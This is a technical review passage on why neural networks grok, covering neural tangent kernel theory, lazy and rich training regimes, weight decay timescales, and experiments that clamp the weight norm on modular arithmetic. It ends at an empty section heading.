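When training corrects a network's answer on one example, it changes weights that the network also uses for other examples. Let $f(w,x)$ be the output for input $x$ with weights $w$, taken as a single number for simplicity. The gradient $\nabla f(w,x)$ lists how strongly each weight affects this output. To raise the output on a training example $x'$, gradient descent moves the weights a small distance along $\nabla f(w,x')$. The output on another input $x$ then changes in proportion to

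$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(w,x)\cdot\nabla f(w,x').$$

These numbers, one for each pair of inputs, make up the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. If $K(x,x')$ is large, correcting the answer on $x'$ also moves the answer on $x$. If it is zero, $x$ is unaffected. Under gradient flow on squared error, the output on any input follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x)=-\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the training examples $x_i$ with targets $y_i$. So the kernel determines how the network generalises from its training examples to other inputs.

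The kernel itself depends on the weights, so it can change during training. In the kernel regime it stays nearly fixed, and the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights $w_0$:

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The gradients $\nabla f(w_0,x)$ act as fixed features, and training only adjusts their coefficients. With squared error, this is kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts by comparing each new input with the training examples. In the feature-learning regime, the kernel changes substantially, so the network also learns which inputs to treat as similar.

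A fixed kernel makes some patterns much easier to learn than others. On the training set, $K$ is a matrix, and each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of errors across the examples. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\Lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\Lambda t}$. The smaller the eigenvalue, the more time and data the pattern takes to learn.

### Why large outputs and large weights keep features fixed

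A model with a single weight shows how this works. Let

$$f(w)=c\,(w^2-1),$$

where $c$ is the output multiplier, and start from $w=1$, so that the output is 0. Suppose the target is 1. Training ends at $w^2=1+1/c$. The kernel is the squared gradient, $4c^2w^2$, so it grows by a factor of $1+1/c$ along the way. It doubles for $c=1$ but grows by only 1% for $c=100$. A large multiplier turns a tiny change of the weight into a large change of the output, so the model fits its target before its feature has had to change.

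Large initial weights have the same effect. If the weight starts at $w=\alpha$ and $f(w)=w^2-\alpha^2$, again with target 1, the kernel grows by a factor of $1+1/\alpha^2$, so making the initial weight ten times larger is equivalent to multiplying the output by 100. Kumar and colleagues also found this equivalence in a two-layer network. Both the weights' movement relative to their initial length and the network's final performance depended on the product of $c$ and the square of the initial weight scale.

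Making a network wider or dividing its targets by a large number also pushes it towards the kernel regime. Kumar and colleagues mostly varied the output multiplier $c$ (which they write as $\alpha$). They subtracted the network's initial output, because a large $c$ would otherwise make the first outputs very large. They also divided the learning rate by $c^2$, because the kernel is proportional to $c^2$ and a larger multiplier would otherwise speed up all of training.

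### A network that fits first and learns features later

Their main example is a regression task with inputs of $d$ random numbers. The target, $y=\frac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$, depends only on how far the input lies along one hidden direction $\beta$. The network has $n$ hidden units with weight vectors $w_i$ and computes

$$f(x)=\frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \phi(h)=h+\frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2 .$$

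$\epsilon$ sets how well the initial features suit the task. Under the initial kernel, linear functions have an eigenvalue of $1/d$. The target is almost entirely quadratic, and quadratic functions have an eigenvalue of $2\epsilon^2/d^2$. (The paper's main text has $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon^2$, but the derivation in its appendix gives the square.) For $d=100$ and $\epsilon=1$, the quadratic eigenvalue is 50 times smaller than the linear one. A fixed kernel would need on the order of 5,000 examples to learn the target, but a network that can turn its weights towards $\beta$ needs only on the order of 100. With a training set between these two sizes, the network can generalise only by changing its features.

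The test loss of this model depends on just two summaries of the weights, their average $\bar w=\frac1n\sum_i w_i$ and the matrix $M=\frac1n\sum_i w_iw_i^{\mathsf T}$, which records the directions the weights point in:

$$L_{\text{test}}=\frac14\left(\frac{|\beta|^2-c\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{Tr}M}{d}\right)^2+\frac{1}{2d^2}\left\|c\,\epsilon M-\beta\beta^{\mathsf T}\right\|^2+\frac{c^2}{d}|\bar w|^2 .$$

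The first term measures whether the weights have the right overall size, the second whether they point along $\beta$, and the third how much the network relies on linear functions, which are useless here. In a grokking run, the third term grew first, because the initial kernel favours linear functions. The network used them to fit the training data, and its test loss rose. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights began to line up with $\beta$ and the test loss fell. The run used no weight decay, and the weight norm rose.

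Kumar and colleagues conclude that grokking arises when the initial kernel suits the task badly, the network starts in the kernel regime, and the training set has an intermediate size. They measure how well the kernel suits the task by its alignment with the targets,

$$\frac{y^{\mathsf T}K_0\,y}{\|K_0\|\,\|y\|^2},$$

where $K_0$ is the initial NTK. The alignment is high when the targets lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

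Kumar and colleagues varied each of these conditions. With 50 training examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 its training and test losses fell together. A larger output multiplier lengthened the delay, a small one removed it, and a very large one left the network stuck with its unsuitable initial features. Worse initial alignment (a smaller $\epsilon$) also lengthened the delay, but it lowered the final test loss. They think this is because a network with poor initial features has to learn better ones.

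The cleanest test of alignment changed only the labels. The inputs were random, and the targets were an eigenvector of the network's own initial kernel. The network generalised at once when the targets were the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. It generalised late with the 70th eigenvector, and only with more data for the 100th.

Results on other tasks mostly agree. Lowering the output multiplier $c$ removed grokking on MNIST with large initial weights, although the initial weight norm stayed the same. Lowering $c$ also removed grokking in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay there too, and then raising $c$ from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. So $c$ can control the delay even with AdamW and cross-entropy.

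However, the transformer does not seem to pass through a kernel regime in the strict sense, because it grokked even though its loss soon departed from that of its linear approximation. Kumar and colleagues accept that the transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for grokking. They also found that in *Omnigrok*'s student–teacher task, training and test loss fall together throughout. The delay appears only for some choices of the error threshold that defines a correct answer, so the task is weak evidence for any theory of grokking.

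### When the kernel regime ends

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) derives how long the kernel regime lasts, which Kumar and colleagues do not do. The result applies to homogeneous networks with large initial weights and small weight decay. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by $s$ multiplies the output by $s^q$ for some fixed $q$. For a two-layer ReLU network, $q=2$.

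Training starts from $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\bar\theta$ is a fixed vector of weights that gives an output of zero. It follows gradient flow on the loss with an L2 penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. The theorem describes the limit in which $\alpha$ becomes very large and $\lambda$ shrinks as a power of $\alpha$. The transition happens at

$$t^*\approx\frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

For any small $\delta>0$, the network at time $(1-\delta)\,t^*$ makes the same predictions as the best solution available with its initial kernel. At some point between $t^*$ and $(1+\delta)\,t^*$, its weights come close to a different kind of solution. For regression, this is a candidate for the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. For classification, it is a candidate for the largest margin among weights of a fixed norm, where the margin is the smallest amount by which the correct answer wins on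 any training example.

The proof rests on how weight decay acts in the early phase. The weights shrink but barely change direction, so $\theta(t)\approx\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta$. By homogeneity, a network with these weights behaves like one of the original size whose output has a multiplier of

$$c(t)=\left(\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\right)^q .$$

While the multiplier $c(t)$ is large, small changes in direction are enough to fit the data, and the features stay nearly fixed. The multiplier falls to 1 at $t^*$. The table gives values for $\alpha=100$ and $q=2$, along with how much the kernel of the one-weight model above would have to change for the model to fit its target.

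| Time as a share of $t^*$ | Weight scale | Effective output multiplier | Kernel change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 1% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Most of the change happens in the last part of the delay, so a norm that shrinks at a steady rate can produce a sharp transition, which the weight-norm account did not explain.

The formula is almost the same as the one in *Omnigrok*, $\ln(w_0/w_c)/\lambda$, if the critical norm $w_c$ is taken to be the norm at $\alpha=1$. Lyu and colleagues give a different reason than *Omnigrok* for why the norm matters. Scaling all the weights of a homogeneous classifier doesn't change which answer it chooses, so good solutions exist at every norm, and the norm only affects which solution training finds.

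They tested the idea by training a model on 5% of the entries in a 97-by-97 multiplication table. The model is a matrix $UU^{\mathsf T}-VV^{\mathsf T}$, with both $U$ and $V$ starting as $\alpha$ times the identity matrix. At that point each entry depends on its own weights, shared only with its mirror image across the diagonal, so the kernel between other pairs of entries is zero. As long as the kernel stays fixed, fitting one entry doesn't change the others, and the missing entries stay at 0. Minimizing the norm instead favours matrices whose rows combine only a few patterns, and every row of a multiplication table is a multiple of the first. The model fitted its training entries in about 10 steps but took about a million to get the rest right. With $\alpha=10$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the formula $\ln\alpha/(\eta\lambda)$ gives about 230,000 steps, which is within a factor of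 about four of the observed time.

In another example, the correct label depends on only 3 of 100,000 inputs. The early solution spreads its weight over all the inputs, and theory suggests that it needs examples in proportion to the number of inputs. The late solution concentrates on a few inputs, so the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The model grokked when trained on 256 examples.

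Lyu and colleagues then chose data that suit the early solution better than the late one. The model reached 100% test accuracy soon after fitting its training data, but with further training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level. They call this misgrokking. The result confirms that late training helps only if the task favours small weights.

The theorem has limits that matter for modular addition. It requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and its classification part covers only two classes. The late solutions satisfy the first-order (KKT) conditions for an optimum, but a weight vector can satisfy these without being optimal. The time $\ln\alpha/\lambda$ is zero at $\alpha=1$, yet Lyu and colleagues' two-layer ReLU network grokked on addition modulo 97 from standard initial weights after about $10^7$ steps, or $2/(\eta\lambda)$ with their settings.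 So the theorem describes how the delay grows with $\alpha$ and $1/\lambda$ but leaves out a constant that can make up the whole delay at ordinary scales. Larger initial weights delayed the transition in that network, which is consistent with the theorem.

### Why modular addition needs new features

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Do You Grok?* why kernel regression, which generalises well on many tasks, fails on modular addition, and why so many different architectures fail in the same way.

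The reason is that a network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and its random initial weights are drawn from the same distribution for every symbol. Relabelling the numbers consistently would therefore not change how training goes. Averaged over the random weights, the initial kernel for two sums can depend only on whether they share a number. Under this kernel, sums that share exactly one number are close, although their answers always differ. Sums that share no number with 3 + 5 are all equally distant from it, including 2 + 6 and 1 + 7, which have the same answer.

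Mohamadi and colleagues prove that no fixed kernel with this symmetry can give a low error unless the training set contains at least a constant fraction of all possible examples, however large the modulus $p$ is. They also prove that the kernel of a moderately wide network can fit the training data perfectly, so a network in the kernel regime can memorise its training examples without being able to generalise.

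A network that has left the kernel regime needs far less data. The proof covers two-layer networks that fit their training data while keeping their largest single weight small. Mohamadi and colleagues chose this measure because other work shows that Adam tends to limit the largest weight. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the results are:

| Task | Possible examples | Share needed with a fixed kernel | Share needed with small weights |
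|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer to $a+b$ | $p^2$ | constant | $1/p^{1/3}$ |
| Judge whether a proposed answer to $a+b$ is right | $p^3$ | constant | $1/p$ |

For the usual task of choosing the answer, making $p$ eight times larger halves the share that is sufficient. Grokking can occur in the gap between the two requirements, where the training set is too small for the initial features but large enough for learned ones, as in Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task.

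Their experiments fit this account. In a two-layer network trained on modular addition, the NTK hardly changed before the network had fitted its training data and changed drastically afterwards. Smaller initial weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy, though both accuracies also rose more slowly when the network had to judge proposed answers. But the theorems compare amounts of data and do not give the length of the delay. They also do not explain what makes the kernel start to change, beyond the effect of weak regularisation.

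Tian's theory offers an answer: once the output layer has fitted the data, the training signal pushes each hidden neuron towards a peak of its energy function. For a neuron with weights $w$, this function is

$$\mathcal E(w)=\tfrac12\left\|\tilde Y^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Xw)\right\|^2,$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs, $\tilde Y$ the targets with their average removed, and $\sigma$ the activation function. This quantity is large when the neuron's activity goes along with particular answers. Tian calls the fit the lazy stage and this climb the independent stage, because each neuron climbs on its own. In the interactive stage that follows, neurons with similar features push each other apart, and the training signal shifts towards features that are still missing. The signal vanishes as the network becomes infinitely wide, which is the limit where the kernel never changes.

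A usable signal also appears briefly at the start of training, but noise from the random output weights hides it. Tian therefore started the output layer at zero, which sped up feature learning. In deeper networks with little data, learning could be ten times faster, taking, for example, 100 epochs instead of 1,000.

### The error that weight decay leaves behind

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, track the kernel after the network has fit the training data. The effective theory did not explain why the embeddings keep moving once the network's answers are right. Pracher and colleagues attribute this to a small error that remains on the training examples under weight decay. The error is too small to change which answer has the highest score, but it drives the later change in the features.

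The analysis assumes a homogeneous network trained with squared error and an L2 penalty. Let $r=f-y$ be the difference between outputs and targets on the training set, called the residual. The loss is $\frac{\mathcal N}{2}\|r\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, where $\mathcal N$ is a constant that depends on how the error is averaged. Let $\hat\lambda=\lambda/\mathcal N$, and let $t=\mathcal N\eta s$ be the time after $s$ updates.

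Two forces then act on the outputs. The training data pull them towards the targets at a rate set by the kernel. Weight decay shrinks all the weights in proportion, which in a homogeneous network of degree $q$ shrinks the outputs at the rate $q\hat\lambda$. Together,

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-Kr-q\hat\lambda\,(r+y).$$

If the kernel stays fixed, the two forces balance in each of its eigenvectors separately, at

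$$r_j=-\frac{q\hat\lambda}{\Lambda_j+q\hat\lambda}\;y_j,$$

where $\Lambda_j$ is the eigenvalue and $y_j$ the part of the target along that eigenvector. With $q\hat\lambda=1$, the network misses 1% of the target where $\Lambda_j=99$, 10% where it is 9, and half where it is 1. The residual is therefore relatively largest where the kernel is weak, and a task that needs new features has much of its target there.

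### A feedback between error and kernel

The residual in turn changes the kernel. Pracher and colleagues describe this for a two-layer ReLU network, with $q=2$, and follow a single direction: one Fourier wave of the modular addition task. Let $\Lambda$ be the strength of the kernel along this wave, and let $r$ and $y$ now stand for the parts of the residual and the target along it. Then

$$\frac{dr}{dt}\approx-(\Lambda+2\hat\lambda)\,r-2\hat\lambda\,y,\qquad \frac{d\Lambda}{dt}\approx-a\,r-2\hat\lambda\,\Lambda .$$

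The number $a$ measures how much correcting the output along the wave also strengthens the kernel there. It can be positive, as the one-weight model $f=w^2$ shows, because raising the output there means raising $w$, which also raises the gradient $2w$. For a full network, Pracher and colleagues assume that $a$ is positive and roughly constant after the fit, but neither property follows from homogeneity.

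After the fit, $r$ is negative because weight decay keeps the output below its target. The term $-a\,r$ is then positive and strengthens the kernel, while $-2\hat\lambda\Lambda$ weakens it. The residual adjusts much faster than the kernel, so one can set $dr/dt$ to zero and substitute the result:

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=2\hat\lambda\left(\frac{a\,y}{\Lambda+2\hat\lambda}-\Lambda\right).$$

A wave that is part of the target grows until it reaches

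$$\Lambda_*=-\hat\lambda+\sqrt{\hat\lambda^2+a\,y}.$$

A direction that is not part of the target has $y=0$ and decays to zero. If $ay=100$ and $\hat\lambda=1$, a wave that starts at $\Lambda=1$ grows to about 9.

Weight decay plays two roles in this equation, since it leaves the residual that feeds the kernel and also shrinks the kernel. Both effects are proportional to $\hat\lambda$, so for weak decay the growth depends on the slow time

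$$\tau=\hat\lambda t=\eta\lambda s,$$

where $s$ counts the updates. The delay should therefore be proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. The weight-norm account gives the same scaling, and so do models whose features never change, so, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge, this result alone does not show that features are being learned.

More distinctive is that weight decay can be too strong. Suppose the network generalises when $\Lambda$ reaches some threshold $\Lambda_g$. It can get there only if $\Lambda_*$ lies above the threshold, which requires

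$$\lambda<\mathcal N\,\frac{a\,y-\Lambda_g^2}{2\Lambda_g}.$$

With $ay=100$ and a threshold of 8, the limit is $\hat\lambda=2.25$. Just below this limit, growth almost stops before the threshold, and the time to reach the threshold increases logarithmically as $\hat\lambda$ approaches the limit.

A second limit concerns the training data. The network expresses a share $\Lambda/(\Lambda+2\hat\lambda)$ of the target along each direction. If fitting the data takes a share of at least $g_{\min}$ along a typical direction of strength $\Lambda_{\text{fit}}$, then

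$$\lambda\le\mathcal N\,\frac{\Lambda_{\text{fit}}\,(1-g_{\min})}{2\,g_{\min}}.$$

Beyond this value the network can't keep even its training examples right.

### The two grids

Pracher and colleagues first checked that the neural tangent kernel (NTK) changes after the network fits the training data. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 and averaged the NTK over examples with the same answer. Wave patterns across the 97 answers became steadily clearer between updates 3,000 and 20,000, even though training accuracy had stopped rising for much of that time.

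They then trained 7,560 two-layer networks (MLPs) on addition modulo 23, one for each cell of an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. Each network trained for 24,000 updates on 368 of the 529 examples. All used the same initial weights and data split, so the grid does not measure how results vary between seeds.

The outcomes formed the regions the theory describes. With weak decay and low learning rates, networks memorised the training data but had not generalised by the end of training. A band of neighbouring settings produced grokking. With stronger decay, some networks fitted the training data and later lost the fit, and others never fitted it. Among the networks that grokked, the time taken to reach 10% test accuracy was proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

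The other grid, of 42 × 45 transformers trained for 60,000 updates, had a similar layout and the same scaling, although transformers are not homogeneous. On the boundary between memorisation and grokking, the slow time $\eta\lambda s$ at the end of training was about 2.6 for the MLPs and 1.0 for the transformers. The product of learning rate and weight decay therefore sets how the delay scales, but the constant depends on the architecture and has to be measured for each one.

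The curves' agreement with the observed boundaries is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pracher and colleagues fitted the curves to those boundaries. They adjusted four numbers to fit the line between memorisation and grokking in the MLP grid. The best fit puts the kernel's starting strength within 0.04% of the threshold and slows the dynamics by a factor of 25. If these values are taken literally, the kernel would hardly need to grow, which is hard to reconcile with the visible change in its structure. Pracher and colleagues say the values are effective quantities and don't measure how much the kernel grows.

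The same fit gives an upper limit on weight decay for generalisation of $7.0\times10^{-4}$. This is exactly the largest weight decay they included in the fit, so the choice of range may have determined the limit. They also placed the boundaries for fitting the training data and for unstable learning rates by matching them to the observed outcomes. The grid therefore supports the general shape of the boundaries and the scaling with $1/(\eta\lambda)$, but not the predicted values of the limits.

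An intervention gives more direct support for the role of the kernel. If the kernel starts closer to the threshold, the delay should be shorter. Pracher and colleagues trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97, with the same initial weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 updates only, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its averaged kernel towards that of a previously trained network. The penalized networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

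So features that suit the task early on make generalisation happen earlier. But the penalty also passed on information about the task, because the trained network's kernel reflects how the answers are arranged, and about half of each pair's test examples had been in that network's training set. The penalty also changed many waves at once, whereas the two-variable system models only one and ignores its interactions with the others. The derivation also assumes full-batch gradient descent with small steps, squared error and an L2 penalty, so it does not cover the transformers trained with AdamW and cross-entropy that most researchers have used to study grokking.

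## Does the weight norm cause the delay?

The claim that the weight norm causes the delay can mean four things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the norm falls when networks grok, that it must fall for them to grok, that making it fall is enough for a network to generalise, or that its size sets how long generalisation takes.

### The norm at the moment of grokking

The weight norm does fall in the usual set-up, modular arithmetic with AdamW. The most detailed measurements are in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, by Khanh and three colleagues. They trained two-layer networks with learned embeddings on modular addition and counted a network as having grokked when it reached 90% test accuracy. The norm rose while a network memorised, peaked around step 340, and then fell under weight decay, and the network grokked during this fall.

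The norm at that point hardly varied. For addition modulo 59, it was between 54.8 and 56.4 for training fractions from 0.30 to 0.65. With stronger weight decay ($\lambda=3$), it stayed at about 49 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the grokking time changed sevenfold. Manir and Rupa (2026) found a wider spread, about 15% across five networks.

Weight decay and the training loss eventually balance, after which the norm stays nearly constant. Networks that grok at very different times after that point will all have about the same norm, whether or not the norm affects grokking. A similar norm at grokking therefore doesn't show that a network groks when its norm crosses a threshold. The norm at grokking did depend on weight decay (about 49, 55 and 63 for $\lambda=3$, 1 and 0.3), which Khanh and colleagues themselves think is consistent with a balance of this kind.

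### Networks that grok while their norm rises

Kumar and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the weight norm doesn't have to fall for a network to grok. Besides their polynomial task, they trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. They trained on 90% of the 529 pairs and tested on the other 53. The network grokked while its weight norm rose, and most other moduli gave similar curves.

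Kumar and colleagues also count this against Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory, because the solution that generalised had a larger norm than the memorised one before it. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the theory compares the norms of circuits that produce equally large outputs, and the early solutions in Kumar and colleagues' runs fitted the training data only imperfectly. A memorised solution that fitted the data as well as the final one might have needed a larger norm than the final one did.

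Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks*, studied grokking on two of *Omnigrok*'s non-arithmetic data sets, MNIST and the IMDb film reviews. Both networks generalised with weight norms far outside the "Goldilocks zone", *Omnigrok*'s name for the range of norms where the test loss is low. According to Khanh and colleagues, this happened even without weight decay and with a rising norm. Golechha proposes three other quantities that track generalisation better, including the sparsity of the network's activations. However, a quantity can track generalisation well without causing it, which is also Golechha's objection to the norm.

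It is also unclear how much MNIST runs of this kind reveal about grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) re-examined *Omnigrok*'s MNIST experiment, which used enlarged starting weights and 1,000 training images. At intervals during training, the researchers fitted a new linear classifier to the network's last hidden layer to measure how useful its features were. This classifier's accuracy fell before the network grokked, so training was making the features worse, while the network's own output layer overfitted. Both problems and the delay disappeared under standard training.

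Chou and colleagues therefore call this case spurious grokking. They add that the network reached only about 80% test accuracy, whereas a support vector machine, an older and simpler method, reaches nearly 98%. The 98% figure is typical of training on all 60,000 images, so the comparison may be unfair. *Omnigrok*'s finding that large starting weights delay generalisation on MNIST still stands. But if the late improvement is a recovery from damaged features, MNIST runs that use this recipe are little evidence for or against the norm as the reason networks grok on addition from ordinary starting weights.

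Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report rising norms without weight decay in one-layer transformers that learned modular addition and subtraction. These networks had help, though. The researchers first trained a teacher network modulo 113 until it grokked, and then trained a student modulo 107 to imitate the teacher's outputs as well as learn from examples. (The correct answers differ between the two moduli, so the student imitated the outputs at the position of the operation sign, not those at the position of the answer.)

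Students trained with a teacher generalised from only 20% of the table, while ordinary training on the same fraction failed even after 30,000 steps. Without a teacher, networks given 30% of the table grokked with AdamW, but did not grok within 15,000 steps with Adam and no weight decay. So the experiment shows that solutions with a large and growing norm can generalise. It is weaker evidence about the delay, because the teacher shortens the delay and supplies some of the structure that an ordinary network has to learn on its own.

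### Grokking with other penalties

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with penalties on two other properties of the weights. One was the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours solutions with many weights at zero. The other was the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours matrices built from few patterns.

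A model with two weights shows why such a penalty can make the Euclidean norm rise. The model is $\hat y=a_1x_1+a_2x_2$, with one training example, $x=(2,1)$ and $y=2$. The true rule is $y=x_1$, so the correct weights are $(1,0)$. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches $(0.8,0.4)$, the weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that fit the example. Weight decay would keep the model there, and would bring it to the same wrong answer from any other starting point.

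Adding a small ℓ1 penalty, $\mu(|a_1|+|a_2|)$, makes the weights move along the line of perfect fits towards $(1,0)$, because that reduces the sum of their absolute values from 1.2 to 1. Their Euclidean norm rises from 0.89 to 1 along the way. The move takes about $1/(\eta\mu)$ steps, so a weaker penalty means a longer delay, as with weight decay.

Notsawo and colleagues prove that this scaling holds for a wide class of losses and penalties. Once the network has fitted its data, the number of further steps needed to bring the penalised quantity within $\varepsilon/2$ of its minimum is about

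$$\frac{D^2}{\eta\mu\varepsilon},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the fitted weights to the final ones. They state this as the exact number required, but it seems safer to treat it as an upper limit. In the example above, with $\varepsilon=0.02$, the formula gives $10/(\eta\mu)$ steps, although $0.95/(\eta\mu)$ are enough. The theorem also covers only the penalty. Test error falls only if the true rule has the property that the penalty rewards.

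They trained a ReLU network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. Both penalties produced grokking, and the delay was longer when $\eta\mu$ was smaller. In the ℓ1 run, the Euclidean norm rose after memorisation without harming test accuracy. For sparse linear problems, they found that adding layers could replace the penalty, because gradient descent in a deeper linear network tends towards sparse solutions.

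These results are consistent with the weight-norm account's claim that a weak pressure towards simpler solutions acts slowly after memorisation, but they do not support its assumption that the Euclidean norm is the right measure of simplicity.

### Weight decay without a causal role for the norm

Weight decay can also matter for reasons other than reducing the norm. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it pushes a network out of the kernel regime. The features stay nearly fixed only if many weights change in a coordinated way, and weight decay disrupts this by shrinking every weight regardless of its role. Their paper cites a proof by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that the NTK changes at a rate proportional to $\lambda$ under weight decay. This would make the delay proportional to $1/\lambda$ even if the fall in the norm were only a side effect.

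Longer delays under weaker weight decay also don't show that weight decay is necessary for grokking. Nanda and colleagues took them as further evidence that it is, but their networks with weak decay eventually grokked. Many claims that a network can't grok under some condition rest on runs that stopped after a fixed number of steps.

### Why a smaller norm is not enough

Lyu and colleagues' misgrokking experiment showed that shrinking the weights can make a network worse when small weights don't suit the task. In the comments on a LessWrong summary of *Omnigrok*, one of the paper's researchers agreed that just fixing the norm sounds too simple to work on every task.

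Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested whether a smaller norm is enough to shorten the delay on a task where small weights do help. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values, and retrained the sparser network. In such a network, which they call a grokked ticket, test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy. The delay was shortest when they deleted 70% of the weights.

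Deleting weights also reduces the norm. Removing 70% of them at random would cut it to about $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 55%, of its original value. To separate the two effects, Minegishi and colleagues trained two full networks with starting weights scaled down to match the ticket's Euclidean norm in one and its ℓ1 norm in the other. Both grokked much later than the ticket. Sparsity alone didn't help either, as networks pruned to the same degree by three standard methods, none of which uses the finished network, did worse than the unpruned network.

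So the choice of surviving weights matters much more than the starting norm. This isn't surprising, since the choice is based on a network that has already solved the task, so it carries information about the solution. By epoch 2,000, the ticket's weights already formed periodic waves, while the ordinary network's still looked random. The ticket could also generalise without weight decay.

The experiment is a weaker test of the norm's effect on timing because the researchers matched the norms only at the start. Under AdamW, the effect of rescaling the weights once soon wears off, so the smaller starting norm probably wouldn't speed up the full networks much. A stricter comparison would hold a ticket and a full network at the same norm throughout training.

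Minegishi and colleagues also took a network that had memorised its data, kept its weights fixed, and trained only which ones to delete. Test accuracy reached 92% by epoch 2,000. Ordinary training with weight decay was faster, reaching 95% by epoch 1,000. Combining the two was faster still at first, with 82% at epoch 600 compared with 53% for weight decay alone. So a network can go from memorising to generalising by deletion alone. The norm may still matter, though, because each deletion also lowers the norm of the weights still in use.

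### Holding the norm at a chosen value

Testing whether the norm sets the time to grok requires changing the norm while keeping everything else the same. *Omnigrok*'s fixed-norm run did this at a single small norm. Khanh and colleagues used several norms, for addition modulo 59 with a training fraction of 0.40, weight decay of 1 and a budget of 30,000 steps. Once each network had memorised its data, they rescaled its weights after every step to hold the norm at $\rho$ times 54.6, the norm at which unclamped networks grokked. Runs with different values of $\rho$ shared the same starting weights and data. The table gives medians over 16 random seeds.

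| $\rho$ | Norm held | Median grokking time at $\eta=0.001$ | Median grokking time at $\eta=0.008$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at every norm in the table, so grokking doesn't require a particular norm or a falling one. But a higher norm made them grok much later. At a learning rate of 0.001, raising the norm by about 50% multiplied the grokking time by 19. Repeated rescaling doesn't seem to slow the networks, since those held at $\rho=1$ grokked at about the same time as unclamped ones.

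The clamp also cancels weight decay, which makes the result more surprising than the paper suggests. AdamW's weight decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor, and the rescaling immediately undoes this. So neither a falling norm nor weight decay can have caused the clamped networks to go from memorising to generalising. Gradients from the training loss must still have been changing the weights, even though the networks already fitted their training data.

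### The exponential fit

For $\rho$ between 0.85 and 1.15, the medians follow

$$T_{\text{grok}}\propto e^{b\rho},\qquad b\approx 7.4,$$

so raising the held norm by 10% of the reference value roughly doubles the grokking time. Three norms are too few to establish the form of the curve. A power law, with time proportional to $\rho^{6.9}$, comes within about 12% of all four medians in the left-hand column of times, including the one at $\rho=1.30$ where the exponential fails.

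A finer sweep supports the exponential better. Over nine norms from $\rho=0.85$ to 1.25, the curve fitted closely, with $b=7.64$ (95% confidence interval 7.47 to 7.81). At $\rho=1.30$, however, the grokking time was about 0.7 times what the curve predicts. Between two and four of the 16 networks in the first experiment hadn't grokked by step 30,000, so Khanh and colleagues call the median of 27,925 a slight underestimate. But the shortfall remained when they repeated the condition with a limit of 160,000 steps and every network grokked.

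The change at the top of the range is oddly abrupt. The fitted curve rises by a factor of 1.47 between $\rho=1.25$ and $\rho=1.30$, and $0.69 \times 1.47$ is about 1, so the grokking time would have to climb steeply up to 1.25 and then hardly rise. Differences between the sets of runs may explain part of this, but the abrupt change is a reason not to treat the exponential as a law.

Khanh and colleagues repeated the clamp for other moduli, with 12 seeds per condition. In separate fits for 41, 53, 59 and 71, $b$ fell steadily from 7.92 to 7.07. The decline is within the margin of error, so a single value of about 7.5 describes all four, though these moduli span a factor of only 1.7. For $p=41$, the exponential was further off at $\rho=1.30$, where networks took about 39,000 steps instead of the predicted 100,000. For $p=31$, networks held at $\rho=0.85$ didn't grok within the training budget,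 probably because their norm was too small for them to form the general solution efficiently.

The group had earlier reported that a high norm prevents grokking. Those runs stopped at 20,000 steps, and at a learning rate of 0.001 no network held at $\rho=1.30$ groks that early. The group now describes the effect as a delay, and leaves open whether a norm well above 1.30 would prevent grokking.

### Changing the norm once

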